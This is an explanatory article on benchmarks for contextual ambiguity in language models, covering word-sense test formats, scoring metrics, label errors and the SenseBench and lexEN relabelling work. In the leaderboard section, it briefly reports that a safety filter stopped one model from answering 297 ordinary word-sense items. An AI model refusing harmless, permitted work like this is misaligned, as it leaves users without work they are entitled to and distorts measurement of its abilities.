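# Benchmarks for Contextual Ambiguity in Language Models: How Answer Format and Scoring Shape What They Measure

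## What an ambiguity benchmark contains and how its answers are scored

Many words have several meanings, and readers use the surrounding text to work out which one a writer intends. They do the same with acronyms, with names that belong to several people or places, and with sentences that can be analyzed in more than one way. Each possible meaning of such an expression is called a reading. A benchmark for contextual ambiguity is a set of test questions that measures how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arrives at the reading that fits the context. The problem is much older than language models. In a 1949 memorandum on machine translation, Warren Weaver observed that word-by-word translation would fail on literary text, and computational linguists later spent decades building separate components to pick the right meaning.

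Current models mostly lack such a component and work out a word's meaning as part of translating or answering a question. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, surveys this history and argues for keeping the tests even where the components are no longer used, because fluent output can hide mistakes about a word's rarer meanings.

### One sentence, five tests

*DIBIMT* (2022), a benchmark for machine translation, uses the sentence "He poured a shot of whiskey" as an example. "Shot" here means a small drink of spirits, but it can also mean an injection, an attempt to score or the firing of a gun. A gloss is a dictionary's short definition of one sense of a word. A test maker could give a model the whiskey sentence in any of the following forms, shown with simplified glosses and translations.

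| Form | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a gloss | Pick one of: (a) a small drink of spirits; (b) an injection; (c) an attempt to score; (d) the firing of a gun | (a) |
| Judge whether two uses match | Compare "shot" with its use in "The doctor gave her a flu shot" and answer true or false | False |
| Write a definition | Define "shot" as it stands in the sentence | Any wording that means a small drink of spirits |
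| Translate | Put the sentence into Spanish | A version with *chupito* or *trago*, but not *disparo* (gunshot) |
| Rate a reading | Rate the meaning "a small drink of spirits" from 1 (inconceivable) to 5 (certain) | A number close to the average human rating, presumably near 5 |

Researchers call the gloss-choice form word sense disambiguation (WSD). *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the comparison of two uses, called Word-in-Context, which gives the model no list of senses. A gloss choice is a multiple-choice answer, so the model only has to recognise the right candidate. A definition or a translation is an open-form answer, which the model has to produce unaided.

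Translation works as a test only where the other language has different words for the different readings. Spanish does for "shot", but less clearly for "plant" in the sense of a factory. ConceptNet, a public database of word relations, lists *fábrica* and *factoría* as Spanish equivalents in its entry *en plant (n, artifact)*, but it also lists *planta*, the ordinary Spanish word for the green kind of plant. A model that writes *planta* may have identified the factory sense or may have translated the word without resolving the ambiguity.

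### Four levels of ambiguity

"Shot" is ambiguous at the level of word sense. Acronyms are a second level. MS usually stands for multiple sclerosis in a neurologist's notes, but it may stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in a cardiologist's. The third level is the entity name, which different people or things can share. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a machine-learning researcher, and "Jordan's paper on topic models" refers to the researcher. Finally, a whole sentence can have two readings even though no single word in it changes meaning. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either the speaker or the man has the telescope.

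Some test sets mix levels of ambiguity. The one in *Trick or Neat* (2025) includes ambiguous words, ambiguous sentence structures, and phonological ambiguity, which arises when different wordings sound alike.

The level of ambiguity affects how a test maker obtains the list of possible readings. Dictionaries list the senses of a word, glossaries list the expansions of an acronym, and encyclopedias list the people or things that share a name. No similar reference exists for sentences, so someone has to write the paraphrases by hand for each item. The levels also require different knowledge. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned mitral stenosis will miss it as an expansion of "MS", however well the model uses context.

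### When the context does not decide

The whiskey makes the meaning of "shot" clear to almost any reader, but other contexts leave a word ambiguous even after careful reading. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) collects short stories, written by people with some help from GPT-4o, to cover both cases. In one story, Alice and Jeremy grow exotic fruit in their garden, their supply runs low, and they "went out for a date". The word "date" could mean a romantic meeting or the fruit of the date palm. In one ending the couple goes to a supermarket, in another they go to a Hawaiian restaurant with a long dessert menu, and a third version of the story stops before any ending.

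At least five people rated each meaning in each version of a story from 1 to 5, without seeing the rival meaning. Adding an ending changed a meaning's average rating by about 0.8 points, so context had a considerable effect. But it did not always resolve the ambiguity. For the ambiguous stories, ratings of a single meaning sometimes ranged from 1 to 5.

For a story like that, there is no single correct answer. A benchmark that accepts only one will mark a model down for a choice that many readers share, and its score will partly reflect which of two defensible readings the test maker preferred. A 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language technology, used the AmbiStory data for this reason. Its organisers object that WSD tasks commonly assume one correct sense, while missing information and personal opinion also influence what people find plausible. When ambiguity remains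 after the context, a fair test can't require a single right choice. It can instead compare the model's ratings with the spread of human ratings, or give credit to a model that asks the user which meaning they have in mind.

### What an item is made of

A test question, or item, consists of an ambiguous expression, its context and the answer that the benchmark's makers accept, known as the gold label. Multiple-choice items also list candidate answers. For word senses, the candidates normally come from a sense inventory, a fixed list of the senses of each word. The usual inventory for English is WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

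A typical item in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) pairs the sentence "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking" with four WordNet glosses for "building": a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the business of repairing or constructing buildings, and the people who occupy a building. The model must reply with only the correct gloss.

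Another dictionary might have merged the act of constructing with the construction business. An inventory's granularity is how finely it divides a word's meanings. WordNet's is very fine, with more than 40 senses for the verb "run", many of them hard even for people to tell apart. Gloss-choice items show the model how the inventory divides the meanings, but Word-in-Context items do not, even though their gold labels also depend on those divisions.

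*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the word "club". In one sentence the word refers to a sporting or social club, and in the other to an administrative body that makes decisions. The human label treats both as the same meaning, an organised group. A model distinguished between the two kinds of group and answered that the meanings differ. Its answer was marked wrong, though it is hard to call that a failure to understand either sentence.

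### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. It means little without a baseline, which here is the chance score, the accuracy expected from random guessing. For a question with n options, the chance score is 1/n, which is 50% for a true-or-false question and 25% for a question with four options. If the number of options varies, the overall chance score is the average of the items' chance scores. For example, an item with two options and an item with ten have chance scores of 50% and 10%, which average 30%. Calculating the chance score from the average number of options, six, would wrongly give 17%.

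Rating tests have a less obvious chance score. Gehring and Roth count a model's rating as correct if it falls within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation is smaller than that. Under this rule, random ratings were correct 45% of the time, and a program that always answered 4 was correct 56% of the time.

Word-sense benchmarks allow a stricter comparison than one with random guessing. The most-frequent-sense baseline is the score of a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common sense. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) combined five older test sets into one with 7,253 items and an average of 5.8 candidate senses per item. The baseline was 64.8% on the combined set and 49.6% on its verbs, which have more senses. A system that scores 70% on the combined set is therefore far above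 guessing but only about five points above the baseline.

The 64.8% is an F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all items that it answers correctly. Suppose a system attempts 80 of 100 items and gets 60 right. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

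F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here that comes to about 67%. If a system gives exactly one answer to every item and each item has one gold label, precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are equal, so papers on WSD often use the terms almost interchangeably.

Researchers can also compute recall separately for each kind of answer, which sometimes reveals a bias that accuracy conceals. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on Word-in-Context pairs, half of which had matching meanings. Without a list of senses or written reasoning, the models averaged 74.9% accuracy. They leaned heavily towards answering "different", recognising 94.0% of the pairs with different meanings but only 55.8% of those with the same meaning.

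How high a score could go depends on how far people agree with the gold labels and with each other. On the original Word-in-Context test, annotators who had no dictionary to consult averaged 80% accuracy, so a model at 65% stands halfway between guessing and people. Agreement between two annotators also needs a correction for luck. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

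Two of Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados's annotators agreed on 80% of the 50 items they both labeled. If each answered "same" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For ratings, where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5, Gehring and Roth used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and obtained 0.51. They consider that reasonable for a task that depends on personal intuition, but it means that models are compared with ratings on which people agree only moderately.

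### Who or what marks the answer

All these scores depend on how answers are judged to be right. The simplest method is exact match, where a program checks whether the answer is identical to the gold label. Meconi and colleagues used a looser version, in which the model copied out its chosen gloss and a program took the candidate that shared the most words with the copy as the model's answer. When they checked a large sample by hand, this procedure had identified the option the model had chosen in over 99.9% of cases.

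Open-form answers need a more flexible scoring method, such as a reference metric, a human grader or a model grader. A reference metric scores a written answer by its similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-L counts shared word sequences, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. A human grader reads the answer and judges whether it gives the right meaning. This allows for any wording, but it is slow and graders may disagree (two experts who graded the same 100 items for Meconi and colleagues reached kappas between 0.79 and 0.92, depending on the task). A model grader is a second language model that scores the answer. In answer matching, a restricted form of model grading, the grader sees the reference answer and decides only whether the response means the same.

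### Abilities besides finding the meaning

A model that can identify the meaning of "shot" in the whiskey sentence can still fail several of the five tests. To choose a gloss, it has to match the sense boundaries that a lexicographer drew, and to judge two uses, it has to infer those boundaries without seeing them. To define the word, it has to recall or compose a definition, and to translate it, it needs Spanish vocabulary. It can also fail any of the five by not following the output format, for instance by adding a paragraph of explanation where a program expects a single letter. When interpreting any score in this field, it therefore helps to know which abilities the item requires besides finding the meaning.

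Rating items can be especially demanding. The prompt in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) has the model read a story, list the evidence for and against a proposed meaning, and use a rubric to convert the lists into a number. A model that always identifies the more likely meaning could still score badly if it answers 3 where people answer 5.

Zhou and colleagues isolated one of these extra abilities. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, pairs of sentences with a list of possible senses for the word they shared, and had it judge directly whether the word meant the same in both. It was right 61.5% of the time. Then they had the model choose a sense for each sentence separately and checked whether the two choices matched. The score rose to 82.3%. The model could evidently identify the senses much better than its first score suggested, and had lost most of the missing points in the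 comparison. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did not gain from the change. It scored about 95% when it judged directly and 93.5% when it chose the senses one at a time.

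## Choosing a word sense from a dictionary list

Researchers usually test gloss choice in English on the same 26 documents, which total about 25,500 words. A mistake in those documents' labels therefore affects nearly every score in the field.

### Five competitions and one dictionary

The documents come from five competitions in the SemEval series and its predecessor, Senseval. Annotators labelled the words in running text instead of collecting examples of a few chosen words.

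| Competition | Items | Candidate senses per item | Original WordNet version | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 (2001) | 2,282 | 5.4 | 1.7 | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Senseval-3 (2004) | 1,850 | 6.8 | 1.7.1 | An editorial, a news story and fiction |
| SemEval-2007 | 455 | 8.5 | 2.1 | Nouns and verbs only |
| SemEval-2013 | 1,644 | 4.9 | 3.0 | Nouns only, from 13 documents |
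| SemEval-2015 | 1,022 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Biomedicine, mathematics and computing, social issues |

The five sets used four versions of WordNet and could not be combined directly, so Raganato and colleagues converted them all to WordNet 3.0. Software mapped each old label to the new version, and people checked, relabelled or removed any item it could not map with full confidence. These were under a tenth of the items in the affected sets. A single program then determined each word's part of speech and dictionary form. The list of candidate senses depends on both, since a word like "defeat" has different senses as a noun and as a verb.

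They treated SemCor the same way. SemCor is a collection of 352 documents in which people tagged about 226,000 words with WordNet senses. Specialised disambiguation systems learn mainly from SemCor, so they have usually seen no examples of senses that never occur there.

The combined test still had mistakes. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, had a linguist review 5,523 of its items, leaving out SemEval-2007 and words with only one sense. The linguist accepted 72.6% of the labels unchanged and added another acceptable sense to 9.4%. Another 8.0% had the wrong sense, such as the "ties" between a company and the Iraqi Oil Ministry, which had been labelled as drawn contests. For 6.8%, WordNet had no suitable sense, and the rest had errors in word boundaries or part of speech.

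The revised test has 4,917 items. Some accept more than one sense, and a system gets full credit for choosing any of them. The review also changed the estimate of human performance. Researchers had long put it at about 80%, but the linguist agreed with the old labels on 91.1% of the items where the disagreement could only be about meaning. (The linguist was checking existing labels, which probably makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch.)

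Maru and colleagues also released two harder sets. 42D has 370 items from 42 subject areas, and the correct sense in each is neither the first that WordNet lists nor one that occurs in SemCor. The other, hardEN, has 476 items that all seven systems they studied got wrong.

### One item, from sentence to score

A Senseval-2 document about an English village contains the words "An ancient stone church stands amid the fields". In the standard test, "fields" is an item labeled as a noun with the dictionary form "field", which has 17 candidate senses in WordNet 3.0.

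*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt a model receives for this item in SenseBench, the team's testing program and public leaderboard. The prompt marks the word in its sentence and includes up to five sentences before it and one after. A numbered list of the 17 senses follows, with glosses, synonyms and examples where WordNet has them. Sense 1 is cleared, usually enclosed land, sense 2 is a battlefield and sense 9 is an open plain. The model must reply with a single number.

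In the printed example, the reply is 1. A program looks up the WordNet identifier for sense 1, compares it with the gold label and marks the answer correct. SenseBench takes its gold labels from lexEN, a later correction of the 2022 labels. The 2022 labels accepted the "open plain" sense instead, so the program would have marked the same answer wrong.

A random guess would be right one time in 17, or about 6%. But SenseBench lists the senses from most to least frequent, so a program that always answered 1 would get this item right. A correct answer to one item like this is therefore weak evidence that a model used the context.

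Meconi and colleagues, whose models copied out a gloss instead of giving a number, matched the copy to a candidate with this formula:

overlap = words shared by the copy and the candidate ÷ words in the candidate

Suppose a model answers the "building" item by copying the gloss about a structure that has a roof and walls. That gloss gets an overlap of 1, while "the occupants of a building" gets 0.2 because only one of its five words, "a", appears in the answer. This margin lets a model drop or change a word while copying without being marked wrong for it. Dividing the number of shared words by the candidate's length keeps long glosses from winning merely because they contain more words.

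### GPT-4o and the specialised systems

In 2025, Meconi and colleagues used this procedure to test 16 models, from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, on the revised set. They compared these models with three systems built for the task. BEM converts the sentence and each gloss into numerical representations and picks the gloss closest to the word in context. ESCHER reads the sentence together with all the glosses and marks the one that fits, and ConSeC extends ESCHER.

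GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, reached an F1 of 82.3 with no worked examples in the prompt and 83.2 with three. ConSeC, the best system in the comparison trained specifically to choose WordNet senses, scored 83.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among smaller models, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 78.9 without examples, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 81.4. Only the smallest Llama, at 56.3, scored below the study's most-frequent-sense baseline of 65.2.

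The test texts and their labels had been public for years, so GPT-4o might have seen the answers in training. To check, Meconi and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences from news sources and labelled 5,549 words in them by hand. On this new set, called WikiPortal, GPT-4o scored 84.3 without examples, two points better than on the older texts, while ConSeC scored 82.2, slightly worse than before. The researchers' description of this as "unequivocal evidence" against contamination is slightly too strong, since the two sets may differ in difficulty and GPT-4o may have read some of the news stories. But GPT-4o could not have memorised labels that did not yet exist, and a model that depended on memorised answers should have done worse on the new set.

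### How serious the mistakes were

GPT-4o tied with ConSeC but made twice as many errors as a human expert in word meaning. On 400 random items from the revised test, the expert scored 91.25% (35 errors) and GPT-4o scored 82.5% (70 errors).

A second expert then sorted the errors without knowing whose they were. An error counted as serious if an expert would be unlikely to make it, and as borderline if it resulted from WordNet's fine distinctions between senses. GPT-4o made 25 serious errors and 45 borderline ones. In one serious error, it chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise for the phrase "started to cross the street". In a much milder one, it chose the sense of "men" that covers any human being, instead of adult males, for the phrase "five men and women".

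Only two of the expert's 35 errors were serious. GPT-4o made twice as many errors overall but more than twelve times as many serious ones. If the borderline answers all counted as correct, the expert would score 99.5% and GPT-4o 93.75%. The fine divisions in WordNet lowered both scores, but they do not account for the gap between them. The expert also shared only about a third of GPT-4o's 45 borderline errors, so the two did not have trouble with the same distinctions. One person judged which errors were serious, and the sample was fairly small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a difference of 25 to two is unlikely to be due to chance.

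### What the hardEN scores can show

Meconi and colleagues found a much larger difference on hardEN, where GPT-4o scored 45.6, ConSeC scored 7.4, and BEM and ESCHER both scored zero. They concluded that specialised systems do very well on easier items and fail almost entirely on the hardest ones, while language models perform more evenly.

The zero scores are not evidence for this. BEM and ESCHER were two of the seven systems whose shared failures define hardEN, so they had to score zero on it. ConSeC was not one of the seven, but it extends ESCHER and presumably repeats many of its mistakes. GPT-4o was not used to select the items. If the set had instead consisted of items that GPT-4o and six similar models all got wrong, GPT-4o would have scored zero and ConSeC probably would not.

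A system can improve on hardEN while getting worse overall. Maru and colleagues retrained ESCHER on machine-written sentences, one for each sense, instead of SemCor. Its score on hardEN rose from zero to 33.6, but its score on the main revised test fell from 81.6 to 60.8. It gained on hardEN because it got different items wrong than the original system did.

The items outside hardEN have the opposite bias. When Meconi and colleagues removed the hardEN items from the main test, ConSeC scored 88.5 on the remaining 4,582 and GPT-4o scored 85.0. But the removed items were those that ESCHER and six other systems had missed, so removing them was bound to help ConSeC, which is related to ESCHER. Only the full test favors neither system, and the two were level on it.

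On the hardEN items, though, systems tend to choose WordNet's first sense when it is wrong. In an earlier version of the subset, taken from the test before its revision, that sense was correct for only 2.0% of the items, yet each of the seven systems chose it more than 60% of the time. The items are also hard for language models, with GPT-4o scoring 45.6. Some of the difficulty may come from doubtful labels, since the linguist had found something to change in more than half of the items in the earlier subset.

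42D is better evidence about rare senses because its senses were selected by a rule rather than by any system's failures. GPT-4o scored 76.8 on it, while ESCHER scored 54.1 in tests by Maru and colleagues. Language models therefore seem to have a real advantage on senses missing from SemCor. GPT-4o also came fairly close to the rate at which two linguists in the Maru study agreed, which was 79.6% of the items. The set has only 370 items, so small differences in score mean little.

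### The position in 2026

GPT-4o is no longer a good guide to what models can do. SenseBench covers 57 models in 192 runs, where a run is one model with one prompt and one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Philippov and colleagues never edit a prompt after registering it, and they keep every raw reply. An automatic check recalculates the published scores from those replies whenever the program changes. Several of the researchers work for Glite, which is building a dictionary for language learners.

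The test has 4,861 items. It is the 2022 revision, for which lexicographers corrected 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no defensible answer. The table gives the best result for each selected model family as of mid-2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | $10,700 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | $14,555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | $7,227 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% | $368 |
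| GLM-5 | 93.4% | $3,333 |
| Kimi k2.7 Code | 93.3% | $2,565 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.1% | $2,583 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.4% | $1,984 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% | $1,062 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% | $5.80 |

The Claude figure combines answers from two models. A safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering 297 items, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those. Fable scored 95.3% on the items it answered itself.

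GPT-5.5 leads Claude by 0.39 percentage points, or about 19 items. To test whether this gap could be luck, Philippov and colleagues drew thousands of random samples from the test items and recalculated both models' scores on each. Both models are scored on the same easy and hard items each time, so this paired comparison is more sensitive than comparing two separate margins of error. The lead over Claude often disappeared in the resampling. The lead over Gemini, 0.68 points, was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for three comparisons. The researchers therefore treat the top three families as tied. GPT-5.5's nominal first place also calls for some caution because the lexicographers chose which items to re-examine based on where it disagreed with the old labels.

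Costs differ far more than scores. The most expensive run in the table cost about 2,500 times as much per item as the cheapest. This hardly matters for a single pass through the test, which would cost only about $52 even with GPT-5.5, but it matters a great deal when tagging a corpus of billions of words. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 92.4% with reasoning switched off, at $35 per million items. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored about three points higher and cost about 300 times as much. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest doubled the cost and added 0.6 points.

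Specialised systems have fallen about ten points behind the leaders. SANDWiCH scored 85.2%, and the older ConSeC scored 84.9%. A program that always picks the first sense on the list would score 61.6%.

The rise from GPT-4o's 83.2% to 95.6% reflects both better models and better labels. On the uncorrected 2022 labels, the best score on these items is 92.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is about nine points above GPT-4o, so better models account for most of the rise. It is also slightly above the 91.25% that the human expert scored in 2025, but that expert answered only 400 items, which leaves a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the best models and a careful expert are about level on those labels.

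### Why the scores are a ceiling

Philippov and colleagues describe their accuracies as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve without a supplied list. In SenseBench a model only has to select the best option, without having to recall that WordNet has a separate sense of "field" for battlefields or name that sense. The prompt also identifies the word to interpret, and every scored item has an acceptable answer on the list, so the model does not have to detect when the dictionary lacks the right meaning.

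The researchers accepted these limits to keep scoring clean. If models wrote their own answers, someone would have to match each answer to a WordNet sense, and the matching could favour models whose phrasing resembles WordNet's.

The ceiling applies to identifying WordNet's own senses. When GPT-4o explained words freely instead, human graders accepted a larger share of its answers than it got right when choosing glosses, partly because an explanation does not have to follow WordNet's divisions between senses.

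### Why older scores do not form a ranking

Philippov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 scored 73.3, GPT-4 70.4, GPT-4o 83.2 and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters 86.5. Ranking the models by these published scores would give a strange result, with GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 and the small open Llama model above GPT-4o.

The studies measured different things because their sense lists and test items differed. The GPT-4 study took its senses from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network, and the GPT-4o study used WordNet. The full test set compiled by Raganato and colleagues includes 1,301 words with only one sense, nearly 18% of the total, which any system that picks from the list gets right automatically. The 2022 revision leaves these words out.

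The metrics also differed. The GPT-3.5 figure is a macro-averaged F1, but most of the others are not. Maru and colleagues compute macro F1 by scoring each sense separately and averaging the scores, so a rare sense counts as much as a common one. Ordinary (micro-averaged) F1 counts every item equally. ESCHER's ordinary F1 is higher than its macro F1 on the revised test (81.6 and 78.7) but lower on 42D (54.1 and 58.9). Meconi and colleagues list ESCHER at 81.6 on the main test and 58.9 on 42D, which suggests that their comparison mixes the two measures.

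The same model can get very different scores on nearly the same items. Philippov and colleagues ran the standard Llama 3.1 8B to check their program and got 58.8%, which reassured them because another group had reported 55.9% on comparable English data. But Meconi and colleagues had obtained 73.3 from the same model on the 2022 labels. The model had to answer with a number in one test and copy a gloss in the other, and the prompts differed in several other ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The gap matters because the model did eight points better than always choosing the most common sense in one study and almost three points worse in the other.

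## Wrong labels and word senses too close to tell apart

If 4% of the labels in a test are wrong, a model that always picks the right sense will score 96%, because it loses a point on every mislabelled item. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

Wrong labels hardly matter for a weaker model. If it picks the right sense 80% of the time, it makes about 192 mistakes on the 960 correctly labelled items and loses at most 40 more points to wrong labels, which therefore account for at most 17% of its apparent errors. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only about 19 mistakes on the same 960 items, so the 40 wrong labels can account for two thirds of its apparent errors.

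Wrong labels can also rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are mislabelled, and model A picks the right sense on 970 items while model B does so on 960. A's 30 mistakes are all on correctly labelled items, and its right answers on the 40 mislabelled items are marked wrong, so it scores 93.0%. B also makes 30 mistakes on correctly labelled items, but its other 10 mistakes match the wrong labels and count as correct, so it scores 94.0%.

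Models copy annotators' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Correcting the errors found in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but the ranking almost reversed on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

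In word sense disambiguation, Maru and colleagues likewise found that their 2022 corrections did not change the ranking of seven systems. But the best of those systems scored about 82%. The leading language models now score above 90% and within a point of one another, so a few dozen labels can change which one ranks first.

### Building lexEN

Philippov and colleagues made lexEN to remove errors that remained after the 2022 revision. Having three experts check all 4,917 items would have cost too much, so the team used models to find the doubtful ones. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 voted on every item, and an item went to review if at least six of them rejected its 2022 label. The team also used SANDWiCH and a program that chooses among five other systems' answers to help grade how strongly the models agreed on an alternative label, but not to select items for review. The rule flagged 363 items,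 and a threshold of five votes would have added 59.

Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the 363 items. They saw each word in context with all its WordNet senses, but not the 2022 label or each other's choices. They could choose a sense or report that WordNet lacked the right one, that its senses did not cover the usage, or that the text itself was faulty. Any sense that at least two reviewers chose became the label. The team removed an item if at least two reviewers could not choose a sense or if no two agreed.

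| Result of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| Kept: all three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Kept: two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| Removed: at least two could not answer | 27 |
| Removed: no two agreed on a sense | 29 |

Of the 307 items that stayed, 211 received a new label and 96 kept the old one. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the old label for "study" was the activity of inspecting something. All three reviewers chose the written-document sense instead, because the next sentence mentions "the report". One removed item was "mute", in a remark that it would help if political leaders were mute. The only sense in WordNet was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

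### The same answers under three sets of labels

To measure the effect of the labels alone, Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers to the 4,861 remaining items three times. The original labels come from the combined test by Raganato and colleagues.

| System | Original labels | 2022 revision | lexEN | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
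| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +9.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% | +7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | +6.5 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |
| Always the first sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | +2.7 |

The specialised system SANDWiCH beats every language model in the table when scored against the original labels, but trails the best three by about ten points when scored against lexEN's. The order of those three also reverses, from Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 under the 2022 revision to GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini under lexEN. Each set of labels puts a different system first, although the gaps between the three language models are too small to be reliable under either the 2022 revision or lexEN.

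The last round of corrections helped language models far more than specialised systems. GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 answers that the 2022 labels had marked wrong and lost credit for five. ConSeC, a specialised system, gained credit for 113 and lost it for 79.

### Does the method favour models?

A label could change only if most of the GPT-5.5 variants had already rejected it, so GPT-5.5 was bound to score badly on those items before the review, and any change was likely to help it. Claude Fable 5 is a useful comparison because Anthropic released it after the flagging was finished. The corrections gave GPT-5.5 a net gain of 185 items and Claude a net gain of 160. That 25-item difference is larger than GPT-5.5's final lead over Claude, which is about 19 items, so GPT-5.5 is nominally first only because of corrections it helped to select. However, Claude gained 3.3 points and Gemini 2.8 without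 taking part in the flagging, so most of the improvement is not specific to GPT-5.5.

Philippov and colleagues also argue that biased corrections would have put GPT-5.5 on top, whereas Claude scores 68.1% on the 307 reviewed items and GPT-5.5 scores 66.1%. This defence is weaker because those items include the 96 whose old labels the experts upheld after most GPT-5.5 variants had rejected them, and GPT-5.5 was almost certain to do badly on these. It got about 203 of the 307 right, and 190 of those were corrections in its favour, so it got at most about 13 of the 96 right.

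Errors that the models share with the old labels are a more serious problem, because the flagging could not find them. Nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items, and the lexicographers did not receive even a random sample of them. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and report a substitute check with five model families outside the panel. All five disputed only 16 of the unreviewed labels, and at least four disputed 51.

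That check cannot find mistakes that all the models make. For example, in the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", the old label and the scored answers of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all gave "negotiation" the sense of a discussion, but all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

Audits of other benchmarks show why a random sample matters. When experts in the study by Northcutt and colleagues examined ImageNet photographs that the software had not flagged, they judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. The error rate among unflagged items can also be much lower. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag items on which stronger models were less likely to match the label. It classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective,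 against 3% of the rest, though a language model made those judgements. Neither study's rate for unflagged items carries over to word senses, but even a 1% error rate among lexEN's unreviewed items would mean about 46 wrong labels, more than twice GPT-5.5's lead over Claude.

Philippov and colleagues also see the gains as evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the published labels should have repeated the old answers on the 211 changed items. This argument is circular for GPT-5.5, since the reviewers saw only items where GPT-5.5 had mostly disagreed with the published label. The argument is stronger for Claude and Gemini. Land and Bikel did find one suspicious model, Skywork-Reward V2, which rates other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had seen the test data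 or had been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

The review screen may have influenced the lexicographers too. It highlighted the senses suggested as plausible by earlier annotators or the models, without showing the source of each. The team warned the lexicographers in the instructions that the right answer might not be highlighted, but did not repeat any reviews without the highlights to test their effect.

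Most of the researchers work for Glite, the dictionary company, and one of the three lexicographers is a co-author. Under the two-of-three rule, the co-author could not set any label alone. The team also published every reviewer's choices, so outsiders can check each correction.

### Retraining older systems on new labels

If annotators made mistakes in the test, they probably made them in the training data too. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 tagged words in SemCor, the training corpus for specialised systems, for $866. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the existing ones for 21.3% of the words and about 30% of the verbs. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from another developer, did the same job for $155, and its labels differed for 21.9% of the words.

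Disagreement alone does not show which label is right. The team therefore retrained three older systems on the new labels, without changing their design or training settings, and tested them on two sets of human labels that were not part of the relabelling. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5's labels.

| System | Original test, before → after | 2022 revision, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
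| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |

Gemma's labels produced similar gains. These results are stronger evidence than the lexEN scores because no model helped choose or change the test labels. The retrained systems agreed more with human annotators, when they should have agreed less if GPT-5.5 had merely replaced correct labels with its own.

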